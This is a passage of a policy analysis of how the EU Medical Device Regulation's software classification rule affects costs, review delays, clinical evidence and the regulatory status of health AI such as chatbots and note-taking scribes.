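Many makers have since slowed their move to the MDR. In the previous round of its survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 notified bodies had clients asking to submit their technical files later. Twenty-two bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving their devices to the MDR. A second queue could therefore form before the deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

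The extension also covers self-declared software, so a slow review can't by itself force such a program off the market if its maker met the conditions. A new program has no such protection, because it needs its certificate before the first sale. Long waits are therefore a better explanation for cancelled launches than for discontinued products.

### Reviewers have spare time, but reviews are still slow

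By 2025 the shortage of reviewers had become a surplus. Team-NB (2026) said in a press release that its members had cut their in-house assessment staff by 8 per cent and their contractors by 21 per cent, and still had too many. It attributes the surplus to makers suspending applications and postponing procedures, expects the decline to continue until the EU votes on the reform, and warns that some bodies may have to close. New assessors need 12 to 18 months of training, so the bodies couldn't quickly rebuild their staff if makers all came back at once.

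Team-NB has an interest in showing that its members aren't the bottleneck, but the Commission-funded surveys support the same conclusion. Forty-eight of the 52 bodies accept new clients. Lack of staff or other resources made up only about 6 per cent of the reasons bodies gave for refusing applications. The European Commission also found that people in the sector no longer see capacity as a main problem for medical devices, as opposed to laboratory tests.

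Team-NB doesn't publish a figure for all software, but it does count devices that use AI or machine learning. It reported that MDR certificates for these devices rose 40 per cent in a year to 175, while applications halved to 86. Makers of AI software may be waiting to see whether the new Rule 11 puts them in a lower class. However, applications also halved for products without a medical purpose, such as dermal fillers, which Rule 11 doesn't affect.

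Despite the spare capacity, a new certificate usually takes more than a year. Class IIa software normally needs a certificate for its maker's quality management system. In February 2026, 62 per cent of the bodies that had issued such certificates put the usual time at 13 to 18 months, and 30 per cent at 6 to 12 months. Certificates that also cover an individual product take longer. These times start when the contract is signed, usually within two months of the application. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) gives a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate for medical devices generally.

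Part of the delay comes from the makers. The European Commission found that makers and notified bodies account for almost equal shares of the time. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the files they received were complete. Companies that used to certify their own software may well submit incomplete files more often than other applicants, since no outsider had reviewed their work before, but the surveys don't separate the two groups.

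### What a notified body costs

Notified bodies told the European Commission that they charged an average of €43,417 for a maker's first quality-system certificate and €23,469 a year to maintain it. At those rates, a company pays about €137,000 over five years. These averages cover all kinds of devices, but the one for a first certificate falls within the range that OpenRegulatory gave for a dermatology app's auditors. A company that sells a sepsis program to hospitals can probably recover these fees, but the maker of a free hay fever app probably can't.

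The European Commission puts the average fee for reviewing a change to a product's technical documentation at about €52,500. Manufacturers can make minor changes without this review, but a company that rebuilds its app every year could soon pay more for changes than for its original certification.

The fees are still a small part of what manufacturers say they spend. Manufacturers put the full cost of a first quality-system certificate, including staff, documentation and clinical data, at €641,878 on average. Only 25 gave a figure, and they weren't necessarily clients of the same notified bodies. If both averages are roughly right, the fee is about 7 per cent of the total.

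Much of the remaining 93 per cent would also arise in Class I. *A Business Model Framework for Software as a Medical Device Startups* (Martjan, Weimar and Terzidis, 2025) lists staff and the quality system among the main costs of the MDR, and adds notified body fees only above Class I. However, the higher class adds more than the fee, because a maker also has to answer the reviewer's questions and may have to run a study it would have considered unnecessary if it were judging its own file.

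The MDR's stricter evidence rules can be hard to meet even for simple software. A maker can rely on studies of an existing product if it shows that its own is equivalent, but the MDR requires it to compare the two products' algorithms, and Svempe's review points out that competitors keep theirs secret. The maker of a new hay fever app could therefore need its own clinical data even in Class I.

### What 35 software makers reported

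Svempe's survey is the most direct evidence on software. In April and May 2025, Svempe wrote to all 691 addresses and sent two reminders. Thirty-seven of the addresses didn't work. Thirty-five companies replied, a response rate of 5.35 per cent, and 31 of them were small or medium-sized.

| What companies reported | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Significant or severe impact from extra costs | 31 | 35 |
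| Significant or severe impact from extra time | 22 | 35 |
| Significant or severe impact from clinical evidence requirements | 22 | 35 |
| Significant or severe impact from classification problems | 11 | 35 |
| Problems with notified bodies | 20 | 29 that needed one |
| Cancelled a launch because of the MDR | 6 | 26 that had planned one |
| Discontinued a product because of the MDR | 8 | 23 that had ever had more than one |
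| Leaving the EU market with at least one product, or already gone | 6 | 35 |
| Planning or considering closing down | 10 | 35 |

Svempe describes the six companies in the second-to-last row as exiting the EU market, but the question was only about withdrawing at least one product from the EU while still selling it elsewhere. Some may still sell other products in Europe. The ten companies in the last row include any that had only considered closing.

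The survey shows that withdrawals happen, but too few companies replied for these shares to be applied to all software makers. Companies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would make the effects look larger than they are. If none of the 619 companies that received the email but didn't reply had discontinued a product, the true share would be just over 1 per cent. The survey could also understate withdrawals, because companies that had already closed could hardly reply. The figure for discontinued products also leaves out the 12 companies that had only ever had one product, and a company that drops its only product may well close.

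The questions were also about the MDR as a whole, not about Rule 11. Svempe came closest to isolating the effect of the class change by comparing the 15 companies whose products had moved up from Class I with 16 whose products had not moved. All 31 had worked under the old directive. The two groups did not differ significantly in the impact they reported from costs, delays or evidence requirements. Svempe concludes that these were challenges for all companies, whether or not their products had moved up.

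This is some evidence against blaming Rule 11 for everything, but it is weak. As Svempe acknowledges, a sample this small can miss small or moderate effects. The comparison group is a bigger problem. Only six of the 35 companies said they didn't need a notified body, so at least 10 of the 16 companies in the comparison group did need one. Svempe was therefore mostly comparing companies that had just acquired a notified body with companies that already had one. Comparing companies that left Class I with companies that stayed would better show the effect of leaving.

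It would also help to know whether the eight companies that discontinued products were among the 15 that had moved up. Svempe doesn't report this but offers the data to researchers on request. With such small numbers, the answer would be only weak evidence.

### Withdrawals across all devices

Surveys of the wider industry are larger but even less specific to Rule 11. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, surveyed manufacturers in 2024 about orphan devices, which serve people with rare conditions. The European Commission reports that 52 per cent of manufacturers intended to transfer theirs to the MDR, while 29 per cent intended to transfer none. Orphan devices have few buyers to share the cost of certification, as does some software. But these figures don't separate software from implants, or products that changed class from those that didn't.

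*Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) mentions a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, in which more than half of device companies had cut their product range because the rules were complex. These included companies whose products were already in Class III and never changed class.

The European Commission asked manufacturers why they discontinued devices. Common answers were that revenue didn't justify the cost of approval, that few people bought the product, or that it was near the end of its life. The first answer could easily apply to a hay fever app that had moved to Class IIa. Manufacturers would have withdrawn products near the end of their life under any law.

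Notified bodies also record certificates that end early. Team-NB counted 1,090 in 2025, up from 714 in 2024, but its members reported 1,881 in 2016, before lawmakers adopted the MDR. The reasons in 2025 ranged from bankruptcies and refused audits to makers changing their notified body, so a withdrawn certificate doesn't always mean a withdrawn product. The figures exclude self-declared software, which has no certificate to withdraw.

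Since January 2025, makers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients. The European Commission had received 40 such notices by the time of its evaluation, about a third of them for devices with no alternative. These figures are reassuring about critical devices, but the maker of a hay fever app could close without having to notify anyone.

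The European Commission concludes that it can't yet credibly estimate how far the new laws alone have affected the availability of devices, because it has no reliable count of what was on sale before, and supply chains and demand changed as well. It therefore can't isolate the effect of a single MDR classification rule either.

Svempe doesn't name any of the discontinued products. The clearest named case is still the Dermanostic skin app, which was plainly withdrawn because of its class. But a new version replaced it, so patients didn't permanently lose the service.

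### Telling the four causes apart

The four possible causes affected different groups of software. This makes it possible, in principle, to separate them:

| Cause | Software that stayed in Class I | Software that moved from Class I to IIa | Software already in Class IIa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter evidence rules | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Deadline for a new certificate | Not affected | Affected | Affected |
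| Too few reviewers | Not affected | Affected | Affected |
| Change of class | Not affected | Affected | Not affected |

These causes worked together, so their effects can't be separated and added up. The shortage of reviewers didn't affect programs that stayed in Class I. Programs that moved to Class IIa faced a long wait in 2022 because Rule 11 required a notified body to review them and there were too few notified bodies. Removing either cause would have prevented the long wait. Critics can fairly blame Rule 11 for delays to this software, though its defenders can reply, also fairly, that more reviewers would have prevented many of them.

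The shortage was temporary, and notified bodies now have staff to spare, but the fees and yearly audits continue for as long as a product stays in Class IIa. If companies keep withdrawing low-risk software while notified bodies are looking for work, the cost of the higher class becomes a more likely explanation than the queue.

A researcher could estimate the effect of the class change by comparing the last two columns of the table. Suppose 20 per cent of the programs that moved from Class I to Class IIa had disappeared since 2020, against 12 per cent of those already in Class IIa. Both groups faced stricter evidence rules, a deadline and a shortage of reviewers, so the class change would be the most likely reason for the extra 8 percentage points. The comparison would need companies of similar size, because a firm that already had a notified body in 2020 was probably larger and better prepared.

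No public source has the data for this comparison. Makers have had to use the main parts of the EU's device database since 28 May 2026, but a program that left the market in 2022 may never have been in it. The old European database held some information on Class I devices, though the public couldn't see it. Authorities could use those records, along with their national registers, to list the software that makers had self-declared in 2020. They could then find out which programs are still on sale and ask the makers of the rest why they stopped selling them.

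Better figures on waiting times and costs should be available sooner. Azamatov and colleagues describe a Commission regulation, published in May 2026, that sets maximum times for each phase of the assessment from 25 February 2027. It also requires notified bodies to publish how long their assessments take and what they cost. These figures will be useful for judging Rule 11 only if the bodies report software separately and note which products used to be in Class I.

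## Does a higher class bring meaningful scrutiny?

A company whose program moves from Class I to Class IIa usually waits more than a year for a certificate and pays a notified body tens of thousands of euros. In return, people outside the company audit its procedures and read the file on at least one of its products. It is harder to tell whether this scrutiny leads to better evidence that the software works, because the reviews are confidential and most studies of medical AI don't compare products by class.

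### How a Class IIa review works

The version of the mole app that only gives a dermatologist extra information to consider is in Class IIa under the current guidance. The notified body reads the app's technical file to prepare for its audit of the company. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019) requires reviewers to check a Class IIa file in as much depth as a Class III file and to record their judgements clearly enough for a third party to follow.

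The most important part of the file for a diagnostic program is the clinical evaluation. The company searches for existing data, judges how good they are and runs a clinical investigation if gaps remain. According to Niemiec, EU guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts. For the mole app, the company would have to show that:

- the app's output is linked to skin cancer in the first place;
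- the app processes photographs accurately and reliably;
- its results are correct and useful for the patients and users it is meant for.

The company doesn't always have to test the app on new patients. The guidance says that a prospective study, which follows patients from the start, may be necessary if software predicts a patient's future health or affects treatment. Otherwise, good existing records from the right kind of patients may be enough. Companies must also test whether people can use the product safely, in a real or simulated setting. Niemiec thinks this testing could partly make up for the lack of a prospective study, but it wouldn't show how many melanomas the app misses.

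After issuing the certificate, the notified body audits the company every year. If the company has only a few products and the notified body has already read their files, these audits are expected to concentrate on data collected after sale. The mole app may therefore get only one full review in five years, although its maker might release dozens of updates in that time.

The notified body reviews significant changes separately, but companies find it hard to tell which changes count. *Navigating Medical Device Certification* (Baines, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2022) draws on 22 interviews about certification in the EU and UK. One interviewee, from a notified body, explained that whether a change is significant depends on the device and the change. If the mole app's maker retrains its network on new photographs, the app could start to miss melanomas that it used to detect. The notified body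 may not review the retrained network separately if the maker doesn't recognise this as a change it has to report.

### A certificate can cover files nobody has opened

Suppose a company sells 20 Class IIa apps in one category. The notified body must read one file before it issues the certificate. After that, it must read at least one file a year and at least 15 per cent of the files over five years. Fifteen per cent of 20 is three, so the yearly minimum is the stricter requirement. A notified body that did only the minimum would read about six files in five years and leave the other 14 unread.

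The notified body doesn't issue separate certificates for the Class IIa files it has read, so a hospital can't tell from the certificate whether its app was one of the six. But a company with only one app always has its file read, which TÜV-Verband's *Sampling* describes as a disproportionate burden on small manufacturers.

The Commission's reform would reduce sampling much further, to one representative file before certification and none afterwards unless there is a reason for concern. TÜV-Verband, whose members include notified bodies, argues that this would make systematic assessment impossible. It would prefer to sample 15 per cent of files in the first three years and then adjust the share to the company's record. MedTech Europe (2025), which represents manufacturers, argues instead that the current sampling adds little value, though its paper is about laboratory tests. Neither side's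 case seems to be based on figures for how often sampling uncovers a serious problem, which would help to settle the disagreement.

### What changes in Classes IIb and III

Moving to Class IIb matters mainly to companies with many apps, because the notified body samples from narrower groups. If the 20 apps fell into six groups, the notified body would have to read six files instead of one before issuing the certificate. For Class IIb devices that deliver medicines, such as infusion pumps, it must also check the clinical evaluation of every product.

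Class III brings a bigger change in the evidence. The notified body reads every file, and the maker must publish a summary of the product's safety and clinical performance and normally run a clinical investigation. But notified bodies seem to put hardly any software in Class III. For most software companies, the higher class mainly means that a reviewer judges whether their existing evidence is good enough.

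### Reviewers disagree about what is good enough

The MDR requires "sufficient clinical evidence" but doesn't define it. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, a paper from an EU research project, points out that the guidance doesn't help much. One guidance document, written for devices approved under the old directives, ranks evidence in 12 levels. The top level is "high-quality clinical investigations", but the document doesn't describe the methods that would make an investigation high-quality.

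Oltmanns, D'Agosto and Spitzenberger (2025), in *"Appropriateness" of Clinical Data Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, asked reviewers from eight notified bodies to judge the same hypothetical product. It was a new Class IIb device that inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide during keyhole surgery. Surgeons have used similar devices for decades. The reviewers disagreed about the evidence the maker would need before selling it:

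| What the reviewer would accept | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and other non-clinical tests | 2 |
| Preferably clinical data, though non-clinical tests might be enough | 2 |
| Clinical data from similar devices in general | 1 |
| Clinical data from one equivalent device | 1 |
| Clinical data, with a strong need for it, though an equivalent device's data might be enough | 2 |

The researchers had planned to approach every notified body but stopped after eight interviews because the disagreement was already clear. They also asked the reviewers to ignore the MDR and use their own professional judgement. Six then considered non-clinical tests sufficient, and only one wanted clinical data from the new device itself. So at least two reviewers were asking for data they would not have considered necessary without the law.

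This supports the complaint that a higher class can mean more paperwork without more safety, at least for familiar hardware. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no laboratory test can show how well a mole app works on real patients. The study is also small, and the interviewer usually represents manufacturers. It included only one reviewer from each notified body, so it can't show whether the bodies have different policies or the reviewers have different opinions.

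People interviewed by Baines and colleagues, including some from notified bodies, reported differences both within and between organisations. One consultant said the manufacturer always loses such disagreements. A company can't easily avoid them by asking in advance, because notified bodies aren't allowed to act as consultants.

### Refusals and incomplete files

According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, notified bodies had refused 989 applications by the end of February 2026, about 3 per cent of those they had received. Few of these refusals seem to have been based on the product itself. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that, up to February 2025, 39 per cent of refusals were for incomplete applications and 26 per cent were because the product was outside the notified body's area of competence.

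Reviewers usually send questions back to the maker, who may add a study, drop a claim or give up, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that they approve almost everything as submitted. Eglovitch reported that, according to Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, 65 per cent of files submitted under the MDR lacked at least half of the required information. Files seem to be improving. In Team-NB's survey, the lowest category, under 25 per cent complete, shrank from 57 per cent in 2021 to 23 per cent in 2025, although it is unclear from the chart whether these are percentages of files or of notified bodies.

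These figures show that reviewers make companies supply a lot of missing documents. They don't show whether the missing documents were clinical studies or, say, a properly formatted risk table. Team-NB's count of withdrawn certificates also doesn't show how many were withdrawn after a negative assessment.

### Published evidence for radiology AI

Since outsiders can't read the files, researchers have looked for published studies instead. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) searched for peer-reviewed papers on each of 100 CE-marked AI products that help radiologists interpret images. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) updated the survey in a paper also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers 173 products on sale in March 2023.

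Both surveys grade the evidence on six levels. The first two cover whether the software works technically and how accurate it is on its own. The other four cover whether it improves a radiologist's diagnosis, changes treatment, helps patients or is worth its cost to society. The table shows the best evidence for each product, with separate figures for the 85 products in both surveys.

| Best published evidence | All 100 products, 2020 | All 173 products, 2023 | Same 85 products, 2020 | Same 85 products, 2023 |
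|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Technical performance or accuracy (levels 1–2) | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| Effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs (levels 3–6) | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

This is a big improvement, though much of it probably comes from products having been on sale longer. Among the 85 older products, 81 per cent had at least one paper by 2023. Judging by the percentages, only about half of the 88 newer ones did. The quality of the studies improved less. More used data from several hospitals, but the share independent of the vendor fell from 49 to 45 per cent and the share that were prospective fell from 19 to 16 per cent. Both falls could be due to chance.

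Not every product needs evidence at the higher levels. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough for a program that only makes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise make by hand, and that larger trials would just raise its price. But if a product has no published evidence, a hospital has only the vendor's word and the CE mark to rely on.

### Old certificates and new ones

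Every product in the 2020 survey was on the market under the old directive, since the MDR didn't apply until May 2021. Thirty-two were in Class I, 53 were in Class IIa, and the researchers couldn't determine the class of the other 15. They didn't compare the evidence by class, but at least 17 of the Class IIa products must have had no peer-reviewed evidence, because only 36 products in the whole survey had any. So under the directive, a notified body's certificate did not guarantee that a buyer could find any peer-reviewed evidence for a product.

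That isn't necessarily true of certificates under the MDR, which has stricter rules on evidence and on notified bodies. The European Commission found that under the directives, member states had designated and monitored notified bodies differently, which left patients unevenly protected. An old Class IIa certificate may therefore have involved a weaker review than a new one.

The 2023 figures don't show whether a higher class brings meaningful scrutiny, because few of the products were new enough to need an MDR certificate. Companies launched 44 of them in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the MDR and partly to a crowded market in which investors were losing interest. Older products could stay on sale under the transition rules, so most of the 173 may not have had an MDR certificate yet. The improvement since 2020 may be partly due to companies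 preparing for the MDR, but the survey can't separate this from the effect of time.

### Comparing the classes in eye care

A review of AI for eye images gives enough detail for a rough comparison between Class I and Class IIa. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, identified 36 products, most of them for detecting eye damage caused by diabetes. They list each product's class and its best published evidence but don't compare the two. Counting the products in their tables gives this result:

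| Best published evidence | Class I (10 products) | Class IIa (23 products) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (20%) | 4 (17%) |
| Study of existing data | 4 (40%) | 8 (35%) |
| Prospective study or data from routine use | 4 (40%) | 11 (48%) |

The two classes look much the same. (The review's text mentions seven products without published evidence, but its table shows only six.) With ten products in Class I, one product changes a share by 10 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The comparison also doesn't account for how good the studies were, and the review doesn't record which law each product was approved under. Still, if a notified body's involvement had transformed the published evidence, we should see some sign of it here.

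One Class I product, iGradingM, has been part of Scotland's national screening programme for over a decade. A screening service that wants proof before it buys can evidently get it from a company that certified its own software. Antonissen and colleagues single out two breast-screening trials, MASAI and PRAIM, as high-level evidence. These trials tested Transpara and Vara, which *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists in Class IIb. Both products were already on sale when the results came out, so certification didn't depend on these trials either.

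American regulators have asked for more evidence. Only three of the 36 eye products were approved in the United States, and all three had prospective trials at several sites. The FDA set this standard when it reviewed the first such product as a new type of device, and the next two companies ran similar trials. Ong and colleagues believe that several approvals under the MDR relied on existing data alone. All three American-approved products are in the American Class II, the middle of three classes, so the evidence the FDA demanded probably mattered more than the class.

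### Incidents and recalls

If outside review made software safer, products in the higher classes might have fewer incidents than similar products in Class I. No public EU figures seem to make this comparison for medical software. Simple incident totals for each class would be misleading, because makers of higher-class software might report more incidents even if their products were better. Their software deals with more serious diseases, so its mistakes do more harm, and they face yearly audits of how they handle complaints. As with the mole app, many errors would never appear in the figures.

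Some American evidence suggests that clinical testing matters. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article about the language people use for AI, cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. About a quarter had no clinical performance study. The article also cites a finding that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled.

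Companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, so the missing studies may not have caused the recalls. But a device's class is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because most American AI devices are in the same class. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' survey, 49 of the 51 radiology products with FDA approval were in Class II. The finding therefore supports requiring clinical studies more than it supports moving products up a class.

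### What the public can see

Because the old European database was closed to the public, van Leeuwen and colleagues had to ask vendors for certificates to check which products had a CE mark. The new database, EUDAMED, lets anyone look up a device's maker, risk class and certificate, if the maker has registered the device. Registration was incomplete before it became compulsory. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 Class IIb imaging products. The first three it lists, from Siemens Healthineers, Annalise.AI and Delft Imaging, had no EUDAMED entry.

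The evidence behind a certificate and the notified body's report on it are confidential. Makers must publish a summary only for Class III products and implants. If notified bodies applied Rule 11 literally, the maker of a melanoma app would have to publish a summary. Because they put most software in Class IIa or IIb, buyers can see that a review took place but can't see the evidence the reviewers read. Makers also don't have to publish what they learn about a program's performance after sale.

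Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, such as how their algorithms work, but that hardly justifies hiding how many melanomas an app found in testing or how many patients took part. The FDA publishes summaries of the main trials for the eye products it has approved, and companies still sell those products in the US. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that EUDAMED should include the data behind each CE mark. The data would help a hospital more than knowing that a product is in Class IIa, and would let researchers check the reviewers' work.

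### Better evidence or more paperwork?

When software moves to Class IIa, someone outside the company reads its documentation. But the class doesn't require any particular kind of study, and reviewers differ on what they would accept. On the available evidence, a higher class reliably produces more complete documentation. It plausibly leads to better clinical evidence too, but that is unproven.

A researcher could settle this by comparing the evidence for the same programs before and after their first outside review. Companies that certified their own software already had a clinical evaluation. The researcher could check it against the version a notified body later approved, and count how many companies ran a new study, narrowed their claims or corrected a fault because a reviewer asked them to. Programs already in Class IIa could serve as a control group, since the MDR raised the evidence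 requirements for them too.

If most of the changes were reformatted documents, the critics would be right about the paperwork. Notified bodies already have the files and their own lists of questions, but would need the makers' permission to share them. The Commission could instead ask each notified body for anonymous totals, as it already does for applications and certificates.

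## How wording and exemptions keep AI outside review

A maker writes its product's intended purpose, so it can reduce scrutiny by changing the wording instead of the product. More modest claims can move the mole app from Class III to Class IIa. If the maker sold the app as a photo diary, it would fall outside the classes, because storing pictures is not a medical purpose.

Calling the mole app a diary wouldn't help its maker much. If the app stopped assessing moles, few people would want it, and if it kept assessing them, the label would plainly be false. Chatbot makers can use wording to avoid review far more easily. The same chatbot can explain a disease to one user and tell the next whether to stop taking a drug, and its maker can advertise the first use without mentioning the second.

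### Ten design questions for a stroke chatbot

*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examined how small design choices change the legal status of a chatbot for people who have gone home after a stroke. Drawing on their experience of developing such a chatbot in the Czech Republic, two human-computer interaction specialists wrote ten design questions, listed several options for each and judged how each option would affect the chatbot's status under the MDR, the AI Act and data protection law. Four legal scholars then criticised the results in writing. The group agreed after three rounds of this, and a stroke doctor checked that the conclusions made clinical sense.

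The ten questions cover three functions:

- **Answering health questions:** who the chatbot is for, what it answers, how directly its replies guide action, whether it offers advice unprompted, what data it uses, how it generates answers, and what it does with health details that users volunteer.
- **Monitoring recovery:** what the collected data are for, and how the chatbot handles signs of danger.
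- **Encouraging treatment:** when encouragement turns into manipulation.

The table below pairs some of the replies that Marsfeldt and colleagues discuss.

| What changes | Probably not a device | Probably a device |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Tells the general public that a daily walk is good for well-being | Gives stroke survivors the same tip to help them regain movement |
| The chatbot's role | Explains what aphasia is | Answers whether the user can drink wine while on stroke medication |
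| How directly it guides action | Describes facial drooping and arm weakness as possible signs of a stroke | Assesses the user's own symptoms and tells them to seek emergency care |
| Whether it checks treatment | Repeats the time for taking a blood thinner from the medical record | Tells the user that they have the time wrong |
| What prompts the advice | Shows everyone a tip about staying active | Reminds a user to take a medicine because of their high blood pressure |

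A chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because it advises people to see a doctor or gives one odd reply. But a pattern of replies that contradict its stated purpose could lead an authority to reassess it. Marsfeldt and colleagues place the important change at the point where the chatbot systematically assesses a user's own situation and makes a specific recommendation.

If a chatbot is a device because its replies guide diagnosis or treatment, it is expected to fall in Class IIa or above, even if a professional oversees it. A chatbot that counts as a device only because of who it is for might stay in Class I. Changing a few words in a typical reply can therefore move a company from no device regulation to yearly audits by a notified body.

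The researchers made these interpretations without any authority or notified body taking part, and they warn that regulators may disagree. Some of the readings look lenient. Marsfeldt and colleagues would normally put a chatbot that collects but does not interpret a patient's answers for a doctor in Class I, whereas the Hamburg court put a similar dermatology app in at least Class IIa. The researchers also think that a chatbot marketed as an "AI doctor" could still count as an educator if it gives only general information. A company would be unwise to rely on this, because promotional material is part of the intended purpose under the MDR.

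### When a safety feature raises the class

Some recovery questionnaires ask whether the patient has had thoughts of suicide or self-harm. On paper, the answers took weeks to reach a clinician, so nobody expected an immediate response. A chatbot receives the answer at once, and Marsfeldt and colleagues argue that its maker may have to do something about it. The maker's choice of safeguard affects the chatbot's status:

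- Showing the number of a crisis line generally changes nothing.
- Alerting a clinician automatically makes the chatbot a device, probably in Class IIb, even if the maker had collected the answers only for statistics.
- Counselling the user could put it in Class III.

The maker could delete the question instead, but stroke survivors have a higher risk of suicide, and the researchers think ignoring that risk could be negligent.

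It is reasonable to have an outsider check an alert whose failure could lead to a death. But the maker of an unregulated chatbot can avoid that check by showing a phone number instead, so it has a financial reason to choose the weaker safeguard even if an alert would help more people.

Companies can split the product so that one Class IIb feature doesn't put the whole chatbot in Class IIb. Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest that a general well-being chatbot could call up a separate questionnaire module when a patient needs it, so that only the module would need a certificate. They warn that regulators may treat the two as one product if the maker integrates them tightly or sells them as a single clinical solution.

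They also describe launching a simple version in Class I and adding riskier functions later. That can be a sensible way to learn from users, but only the few medical programs that fit into Class I can do it.

### A certified chatbot and its uncertified rivals

Chatbots can pass a notified body's review. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from a German technology organisation, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in Class IIb. The product uses a large language model to help health professionals choose diagnoses and treatments. It searches a database of validated medical sources and cites them in its answers, so a doctor can check where a recommendation comes from. VDE helped the company through certification, so it is not a neutral judge of the product. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* notes that ventilators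 and infusion pumps are in the same class.

If a doctor asks Prof. Valmed which blood thinner suits a patient with kidney disease and the answer seriously harms the patient, Prof. Valmed's maker must report the incident once it learns of it. A notified body also audits the maker every year. If a general-purpose chatbot gave the same answer word for word, the MDR would require neither of its maker. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that such chatbots normally fall outside the regulation because their makers don't intend them for medical purposes and warn users not to rely on them for health advice.

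Far more people use the second kind. According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI said 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and Microsoft said its Copilot products answer 50 million health questions a day. Many of these users are patients, who are less able than Prof. Valmed's professional users to spot a bad answer.

A certificate doesn't prove that Prof. Valmed gives better answers than ChatGPT, but there is reason to want outside review of consumer chatbots too. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation by an official at Australia's device regulator, the TGA, cites a study in which chatbots working alone identified the right condition in 95 per cent of cases. When members of the public used them, they identified relevant conditions in less than 35 per cent. Newer models may do better, but most of that gap came from how people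 and chatbots worked together. A company would need to test its chatbot with real users to find such a problem, and a notified body could ask whether it had done so.

OpenAI moved closer to the medical device boundary in January 2026 when it launched ChatGPT Health, which can use people's health records. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law centre, reports that OpenAI offers the tool for understanding test results and preparing for appointments but says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Marsfeldt and colleagues think a health-focused chatbot can become a device if it uses what people disclose to personalise its advice. On that reading, ChatGPT Health would be a strong candidate for regulation in the EU, despite the disclaimer.

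Harradine also quotes a news report that the product advised staying at home or booking a routine appointment in 51.6 per cent of cases in which someone needed to go to hospital immediately. If a hospital bought a triage program with that record, its maker would have to explain the result to a notified body.

### More than a thousand chatbots in one store

Anyone can customise ChatGPT for a particular task and offer the result in OpenAI's GPT store. For *Generative AI’s healthcare professional role creep*, Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025) searched the store in September 2024 and found 1,055 health chatbots. They found none of these on the lists they checked of approved or registered AI devices in the United States, the EU and Australia.

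More than half of the chatbots, 587, dealt with psychology. Patients were the only intended audience for 589 and part of the audience for another 338. The names or descriptions of 624 included a professional title, such as therapist, doctor or nurse. A single chatbot, "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", accounted for about 55 per cent of the roughly 360,000 conversations.

The absence of approvals is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. Chu and colleagues accept that many of these chatbots may not need approval, because they only provide information or help with notes. Europe also has no approval for Class I devices, and its database was incomplete in 2024. When the researchers asked the ten most popular chatbots about their regulatory status, seven gave answers arguing that they didn't need approval, but chatbots are unreliable sources on their own legal status.

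But the store also contained products that would be hard to defend, because their makers openly stated a medical purpose instead of using careful wording to avoid the law. "Medical Diagnosis Assistant", used in more than 10,000 conversations, offered "basic diagnoses" in its description. Another product promised an AI doctor for "potential diagnosis". Both appeared to be unregistered medical devices. A better definition of intended purpose would make no difference to such products unless somebody enforced it.

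"Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)" is a different case, because its name combines professional titles with a disclaimer of medical purpose. It is described as offering emotional support but not medical therapy. The question is whether the disclaimer should count for more than the word "therapist". Regulators have had to answer similar questions about another AI product, the medical note-taker.

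### Two identical note-takers

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In July 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on when these scribes count as medical devices. Its rules apply in Great Britain, which still classifies devices under criteria from the EU's 1993 directive but treats intended purpose in a similar way to the MDR.

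MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) describes two scribes that work in exactly the same way, summarising a conversation into notes for a clinician to check. Only the second is a medical device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The maker could presumably take it out of device regulation by deleting that claim everywhere it appears.

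This limits what companies can promise, though it seems arbitrary. A hospital that reads a claim about better diagnosis can expect the maker to have evidence for it, and a company without evidence has to sell its AI scribe as a way to save typing.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), which represents hospital doctors, thinks the MHRA is focusing on the wrong thing. *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that scribes do more than record a conversation, because they select what is important enough to include in the summary. Regulators could therefore treat similar tools differently because of their marketing rather than their effect on care. This objection is serious because a doctor who checks a summary can easily correct a wrong dose but may not notice that the patient's remark about chest pain is missing.

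The college also regrets that the guidance departs from an earlier NHS rule that required suppliers to have a Class I registration to join an official list of scribes. That rule was weaker than it sounds, because Class I devices don't need outside certification in Great Britain either, but it meant the authorities could see which products existed. The technology trade body techUK, by contrast, welcomed the guidance's clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

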